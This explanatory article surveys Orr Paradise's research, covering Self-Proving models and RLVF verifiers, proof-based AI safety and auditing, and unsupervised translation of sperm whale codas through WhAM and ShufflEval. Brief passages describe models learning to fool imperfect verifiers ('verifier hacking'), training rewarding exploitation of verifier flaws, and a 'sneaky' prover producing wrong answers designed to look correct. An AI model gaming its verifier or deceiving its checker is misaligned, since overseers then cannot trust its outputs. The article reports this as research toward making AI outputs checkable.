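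In both RLVF and RLVR, the model makes attempts, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The Self-Proving paper came out six months before Lambert and colleagues' paper, but neither the timing nor the similarity shows that they took the idea from it. Amit and colleagues themselves describe RLVF as the policy gradient method, which Sutton and colleagues published in 1999, with a verifier supplying the reward. Researchers could easily have arrived at RLVR from that older method. An overview in Paradise's lecture slides lists the topic as "RLVF adoption (sort of)".

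A bigger difference is that a Self-Proving model's verifier can still be used after training, because it checks the proof rather than matching the final answer to a stored one. Matching is a common reward for mathematics problems and works well in training, but it can't help a user with a new question that has no stored answer.

Soundness also matters during training. In the RLVF formula, Acc is 1 whenever the verifier accepts an answer, even a wrong one, so training rewards the model for exploiting any flaw in the verifier. "So far, Verifiers have rarely been provably sound," Paradise wrote in his slides for the MIT class. He also asked what could be done about worst-case guarantees, now that RLVF had proved effective at improving capabilities.

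### When nobody can write the verifier

A verifier needs an exact definition of a correct answer. Many everyday questions, such as what a student should say to a professor (an example from Gozon and Tian), have no such definition. Translating them into formal statements is a separate problem, and if the translation is bad, a proof would do little to show that the answer to the original question is correct.

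Even for well-defined problems, a suitable proof system may be hard to learn. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a huge range of claims have interactive proofs, but in the standard construction the prover sends polynomial coefficients, which look nothing like the text that language models learn from. The honest prover may also need an impractical amount of computation.

Each task currently needs its own model as well. Paradise hopes to train a "universal" model that is given a description of the verifier along with the question and can satisfy any verifier in a broad class.

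Other researchers train a verifier instead of writing one by hand. In work by Kirchner and colleagues, which Zhao and Kang summarize, a small language model judges a larger model's solutions. The larger model alternates between an honest role and a "sneaky" role in which it produces wrong answers designed to look correct. The aim is to make the larger model's honest reasoning easier for people to check.

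Pseudointelligence, Paradise's 2023 framework with Murty and Sharma, also has a learned evaluator. One learner builds a model of some ability from examples. Another uses its own examples to build an evaluator, which questions the model and tries to tell it apart from the real ability, as in a Turing test. The framework could cover abilities that nobody can specify formally. However, its result concerns the model as a whole and depends on how good the evaluator is. With a Self-Proving model, the user gets a guarantee about an individual answer from a verifier that has been proved sound.

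### Paradise on trust and AI safety

Paradise's public statements about AI, including his EPFL research statement and his MIT lecture, mostly concern when to trust a particular answer. In the lecture he also connected this question to AI safety. One slide, headed "Containment", places a verifier between a language model and the outside world and cites *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues that set the agenda for the research programme of the same name.

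The last slide lists what he wants to do next. He is working with Yoshua Bengio, Goldwasser, Oliver Richardson and Tal on a proof system with several provers for an "AI Scientist". He and Bourgeat are looking at specialized languages based on Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. His project with Flammarion is about how much data RLVF needs.

He is less sure what will happen if RLVF relies on verifiers that are sound only on average. The slide lists an optimistic answer, that average-case soundness will turn out to be a useful notion; a pessimistic one, "verifier hacking", in which models learn to fool the verifier; and a "pragmatic" one, a position paper.

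### Later work

Amit and colleagues' training methods assume that a proof system for the task already exists. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) expands the set of computations that have efficient proofs to include ones that consult an *oracle*, an outside source of answers. Earlier work on AI safety handled such computations through debate, in which two competing AI systems argue before a judge, but the new protocols need only one prover.

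*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a person questioning a language model. An earlier version of the theory assumed an ideal verifier and independent rounds of questioning. The new version drops both assumptions and places separate limits on the resulting errors.

In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) return to average performance and ask how an auditor could check a company's claims about its own model. Without help, an auditor who wants to know the model's accuracy to within about one percentage point needs on the order of 10,000 scored outputs, which is expensive if people must do the scoring.

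In the simplest protocol, the auditor chooses the 10,000 test inputs and the company scores the model's outputs on all of them. The auditor then rescores a random selection. The company would have to misreport at least 1% of the scores to shift the average by one percentage point, so a few hundred checks would probably catch a false score. Couteau and colleagues show that the number of checks can't be reduced much further. They also cover cases where the company and the auditor honestly disagree about some scores, as people often do when judging whether an output is harmful.

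## How could whale communication be translated without example translations?

Nobody knows how to write a program that checks translations of sperm whale communication, because there is no dictionary or bilingual speaker, and codas, the whales' patterns of clicks, may not have translatable meanings. Paradise asks what a computer could learn from recordings alone, and how anyone could tell whether its translations were right.

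### Project CETI

Project CETI, the Cetacean Translation Initiative, studies sperm whales off the Caribbean island of Dominica and hopes one day to communicate with them. Its members include marine biologists, linguists, roboticists and ethicists. Paradise belongs to its Theoretical Analysis team, according to Interspecies Internet's *WhAM* (2026), a notice for his April lecture. Before he joined, Goldwasser told him that "nobody has the right skill set for this task", as Fishman reports in *We Are One Step Closer to Understanding Whales. What Now?*

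The Simons Institute held its first workshop on the subject in August 2020. Goldwasser discussed it with Gruber and two other researchers in the Institute's video interview *Decoding Nonhuman Communication*. A second workshop followed at Berkeley in June 2023. Project CETI's *2024 Decoding Communication in Non-Human Species III Blog* (2024) describes the third, which CETI and the Institute co-hosted in June 2024, with talks on subjects from dolphin whistles to plant sounds.

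### Choosing the most plausible translator

Computers have learned to translate between English and French without example translations. This works partly because English and French speakers write about similar things, so a fairly simple transformation can line up texts in the two languages. Whales don't share many human topics, such as smartphones, and their communication probably has little structure in common with English. In a NeurIPS 2023 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues therefore looked for a method that doesn't require similar topics or grammar.

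"A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication" defines a correct translation as the one that an imaginary mermaid fluent in both English and sperm whale would give. If the whales discuss something that English has no words for, she might translate it as "(something about echolocation)". A translator's error is the fraction of whale texts that it translates differently from the mermaid.

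Since no one who speaks both whale and English is available to translate, the method relies on a *prior*, written ρ, which gives each English text a probability of being a translation from whale. A language model with a prompt about whales could supply this prior. Such models capture facts as well as grammar. For example, GPT-3 rated "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times as likely as the same sentence with "father".

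The method has three steps:

1. Collect whale texts x₁, …, xₘ.
2. Translate all of them with every translator f in some family of candidates.
3. Choose the translator whose output is the most plausible overall, meaning that it maximizes ρ(f(x₁)) × … × ρ(f(xₘ)).

A wrong translator can produce a plausible sentence, but it is less likely to produce a plausible longer text. Suppose a whale says that it has just come back from the reef, and then that there were a lot of sea turtles at the reef. If a translator turns only the first "reef" into "ocean basin", GPT-3 gives the first sentence about the same probability as the correct translation. But the two sentences together are about 10,000 times less likely than the correct ones, because they don't match. If the translator makes the same mistake both times, the text is consistent but still about 1,000 times less likely than the correct one, presumably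 because sea turtles don't live deep in ocean basins.

### Why richer languages are easier

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate their first model with a puzzle in Welsh. Suppose a reader knows four facts: sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, herring eat mysids (tiny crustaceans), and sharks eat sharks. The reader also knows the Welsh for "eat" and the word order, but not the animal words *siarc*, *eog* and *bennog*. There are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways to match these words with different animals. Each new sentence leaves fewer matches that agree with the facts:

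| Sentences read so far | Plausible matches |
|---|---|
| None | 24 |
| *siarc* eat *eog* | 6 |
| The above, and *eog* eat *bennog* | 2 |
| The above, and *siarc* eat *siarc* | 1 |

After two sentences, the words could stand for shark, salmon and herring, or for salmon, herring and mysid. The third sentence shows which reading is right, because only sharks eat their own kind.

If Welsh speakers only ever said the first sentence, a million recordings would still leave six plausible matches, five of them wrong. More data can't rule out the wrong matches when a language expresses too little.

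The *knowledge graph* model extends this puzzle to random facts about n concepts in English. The whale language covers r of those concepts, and a number α measures how far its facts agree with the English ones, from 0 for no relation to 1 for full agreement. With probability at least 99%, the most plausible translator's error is at most on the order of

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) · √(r · log n / m),

where d is the average number of facts per concept and m is the number of whale sentences. The second term shrinks as the recordings accumulate. The first doesn't depend on m at all, and shrinks only if the language is richer or the two languages agree more.

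The second model, called *common nonsense*, drops the assumption that texts consist of words with separate meanings. It assumes only that some texts, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", make no sense in either language. A wrong translator will sooner or later turn a sensible whale text into nonsense, which rules it out. Here the error is at most on the order of

log |Θ| / (α · min(m, |T|)),

where |Θ| is the number of candidate translators, |T| is roughly the number of different texts in the whale language, and α is now the fraction of texts that are nonsense. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in general. The translator must therefore be simple compared with the language, which is plausible, since a translator needn't know that calves nurse from their mothers.

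Suppose 1,000 bits are enough to specify the translator and 10% of texts are nonsense. With the theorem's exact constants, guaranteeing an error below 10% with 99% confidence requires about 420,000 whale texts, from a language with at least 6.7 million different ones. Fewer might be enough in practice, but the whale model that Paradise later built had only about 10,000 codas to learn from.

In both models, the error falls with more data at about the same rate as it would if every recording came with a correct translation. This is encouraging, but the theorems ignore computing time, and testing every candidate translator would usually be impossible. The experiments used only artificial languages. In the first, English had 10 concepts and the source language had up to nine. As the theory predicts, translation became more accurate when the source language had more concepts.

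### Does whale communication fit the theory?

The theory assumes that the correct translator is among the candidates, that different whale texts have different translations, and that the prior never gives a correct translation zero probability. It also requires the recordings as text, so someone must decide which features of a coda matter.

Researchers disagree about how many types of coda sperm whales use. Biologists traditionally sort codas by the number and timing of their clicks, so "1+1+3" means two single clicks and then a group of three. *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference* (Beguš, Leban and Gero, 2023) counts about 22 types in the clan that Project CETI mostly studies. A later analysis by Sharma and colleagues also considered changes in tempo and extra clicks, and found at least 143 combinations that whales use often, according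 to *Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda* (2026).

Even 22 types would allow five million sequences of five codas, but whales may not use most of them, and the variety may not carry messages. Codas differ between clans and between individual whales, so some of the variety may only show who is calling. The best evidence that codas convey more than that is another study by Sharma and colleagues, in which a transformer used click timings to predict both the next codas in an exchange and the whales' later dives.

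The linguists Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky argued in *Why Only Us* (2016) that only humans have language. Other CETI researchers have reported vowel-like patterns in codas, a comparison that Fishman calls controversial. The translation theory doesn't depend on either point, because it requires a complex system with some common ground, whether or not linguists would call it a language. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Whale Communication*, a talk abstract from the University of Haifa, the speaker argues that sperm whales have common ground with humans as fellow mammals. The theory's error bounds depend heavily on how much common ground there is, which is unknown.

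The wider field also hasn't settled how much data decoding requires or what to do about signals that can't be translated. Both questions were on the agenda of a three-day meeting at the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems.

### Languages invented by AI agents

Researchers can test some of these ideas on artificial agents, which invent their own signals when they have to cooperate. In a typical game, one agent sees a picture and sends a message, and another must use the message to pick out the picture. Unlike with whales, the researchers know what each message was about.

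Paradise worked on two such studies. At NeurIPS 2024, he, Rotem Ben Zion and two colleagues showed that success in a game doesn't guarantee meaningful messages. Agents can pick the right picture every time while using the same message for unrelated pictures. If the second agent has to reconstruct the picture instead, the best strategies use the same message for similar pictures.

In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, a 2025 paper at the AI conference AAAI, Paradise worked with Ido Levy and four others to translate agents' messages into English without any example translations. Messages were easier to translate when the agents had to talk about a wider variety of scenes, which fits the theory's prediction about rich languages. However, the agents' pictures showed things that people also describe in English, so the agents had much more common ground with English speakers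 than whales probably do.

### WhAM, a model that generates codas

The theory starts from whale texts, but real recordings are audio. In *WhAM*, Paradise, Muralikrishnan and colleagues (2025) presented the Whale Acoustics Model, a transformer that works directly with the sound of codas. It takes any recording and produces a version that sounds like a sperm whale. When Fishman snapped her fingers into Paradise's laptop, WhAM turned the snaps into a coda and continued with more clicks.

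WhAM is an adapted version of VampNet, a model that had learned from 797,000 music tracks. Paradise may have discovered VampNet at the 2023 workshop, as the talks listed with the Simons Institute's *Communication in the Service of Coordinated Action by Spotted Hyenas*, a recording from that event, include one with the same title as the VampNet paper. The model works in three steps:

1. A tokenizer converts the sound into a sequence of tokens, each standing for a short piece of audio.
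2. The program hides some of the tokens, and a transformer fills the gaps, using the remaining tokens as context. It does this over several passes.
3. A decoder converts the completed sequence back into sound.

Paradise and colleagues continued training VampNet, first on general animal recordings, including about 17 hours from three public collections, and then on 10,160 codas from Dominica, about six hours of audio. The training took five days on one graphics processor.

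To test the results, five experts in marine biology or underwater acoustics, with between 3 and 20 years' experience of codas, listened to 30 pairs of clips. Each pair contained a real coda and a version of it that WhAM had generated. The experts picked out the synthetic one 81% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they could also look at spectrograms, images of the sound's frequencies over time, they scored 83%.

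In another test, the experts heard 25 separate clips and labeled each as real or synthetic. They correctly labeled 75% of the codas that WhAM had made from walrus sounds, but they also labeled 36% of the real codas as synthetic. They thought WhAM reproduced the rhythm of codas well, but some noticed odd background noise or clicks that started and stopped too abruptly. One said the timing was closer to that of echolocation, the clicks whales use to navigate and hunt. This comment led the researchers to discover echolocation clicks in their training data.

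WhAM did better on an automatic measure of similarity than it did with the experts. By that measure, its versions of digital beeps and of sounds from four other species were as close to real codas as two sets of real codas were to each other. The measure compares whole collections of sounds, so it can miss flaws that an expert hears in a single clip.

Paradise and colleagues also tested whether WhAM's internal representation of a sound contains useful information. They trained a small classifier on top of it for four tasks, and did the same with an untrained network and with three existing audio models:

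| Task | WhAM | Untrained network | Best existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a coda? | 91.3% | 60.9% | 96.8% |
| Which rhythm? | 87.4% | 66.3% | 92.4% |
| Which social unit? | 70.5% | 42.5% | 93.2% |
| Which vowel-like pattern? | 85.2% | 66.3% | 91.8% |

A social unit is a stable group of related females and their young. WhAM did much better than the untrained network, but so did the original VampNet, which had never trained on whale recordings. Training on codas made no significant difference to these scores, so the scores are weak evidence that WhAM learned anything specific to whales. Without coda training, however, the model couldn't make other sounds resemble codas.

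Paradise and colleagues call what WhAM does "acoustic translation" and describe translating meaning as a separate, more ambitious goal. If Fishman had played the song "Last Christmas" to WhAM, the output might have sounded like a whale, but it would not have conveyed the song's meaning to whales.

### Judging a translator without asking the whales

A whale-to-English translator could produce fluent English that is completely unrelated to what the whales meant. The obvious way to check its translations is a playback experiment, in which researchers play sounds to animals and watch how they react. The biologists Yossi Yovel and Oded Rechavi argued in 2023 that real communication with an animal should produce a measurable response from it.

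In *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, an October 2025 preprint submitted for publication, Paradise, Gruber and Kalai propose a way to check a translator without interacting with the animals. They point out that playing recorded sounds to animals can harm them. For example, male sperm whales that heard killer-whale calls broke off their feeding dives and gathered together.

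Their test, ShufflEval, uses the order of a conversation:

1. Split a recording into turns, according to which animal is vocalizing.
2. Translate each turn separately, without showing the translator the others.
3. Ask a judge whether the translated turns make more sense in their original order or in a random one.

The score is the fraction of comparisons in which the original order wins. A translator that invents each turn independently should score about 0.5, because its turns would fit together no better in the original order than in any other.

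Paradise and colleagues made up a dialogue in which a young whale asks to go for a dive, an older one answers that they surfaced only ten breaths ago, and the young one objects that it was fifty. The exchange makes less sense in any other order. Their second example has cows repeating "I'm here. Where are you?" Even a perfect translation of the cows' calls would score about 0.5, so a low score doesn't show that a translator is bad.

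The researchers tested ShufflEval on human languages, where correct translations were available. Fifteen OpenAI language models translated 100 Wikipedia articles from ten languages with little written material online, one paragraph at a time. GPT-5 judged the order of the paragraphs, while GPT-4 separately scored each translation against the English version of the article. Across all 1,500 translations, the two scores had a correlation of 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Averaging the scores for each model raised the correlation to 0.96, so the test was much better at ranking translators than at judging a single translation.

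They repeated the experiment with ten languages that GPT-5 had invented to be very unlike human ones. The correlation was 0.78 across translators and 0.94 across languages. But the translators received a full description of each invented language, which nobody could provide for sperm whales. The experiments show that ShufflEval can distinguish better translators from worse ones when some of them are good, but not that it would work on whales, whose turns may not depend on each other in this way.

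A poor translator can also get a high score. If every turn began with a number that counted upward, a translator could get a perfect score by translating only the numbers. Paradise and colleagues reply that people would notice this by reading the output. It could be harder to spot a translator that recognizes how whales start and end an exchange and invents suitable greetings and farewells. ShufflEval has no proven soundness guarantee, unlike the verifiers in Paradise's work on Self-Proving models.

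The paper also compares learning from recordings with learning from experiments. It generously assumes that each experiment can reveal one bit of the best translator's description. Suppose an experiment takes 2,400 times as much money as a recording, or does 2,400 times as much harm to the animals. For a quarter of the money or harm, a researcher could then collect 600 recordings in place of each experiment and find a translator whose average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most about 0.05 higher than with experiments. That difference is small while even rough translation is out of reach, but it would matter more once translators became accurate. The comparison again ignores computing time, and Paradise and colleagues accept that experiments may be better for fine distinctions and for situations that recordings don't cover.

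Where the order of turns isn't informative enough, they suggest also checking translations against what the whales were doing at the time. Project CETI has begun to collect such observations. Paradise is one of 47 authors of a paper accepted by the journal *Scientific Reports* that describes a sperm whale birth in which other whales took part and reports how the vocal style of the group's codas changed at key moments.
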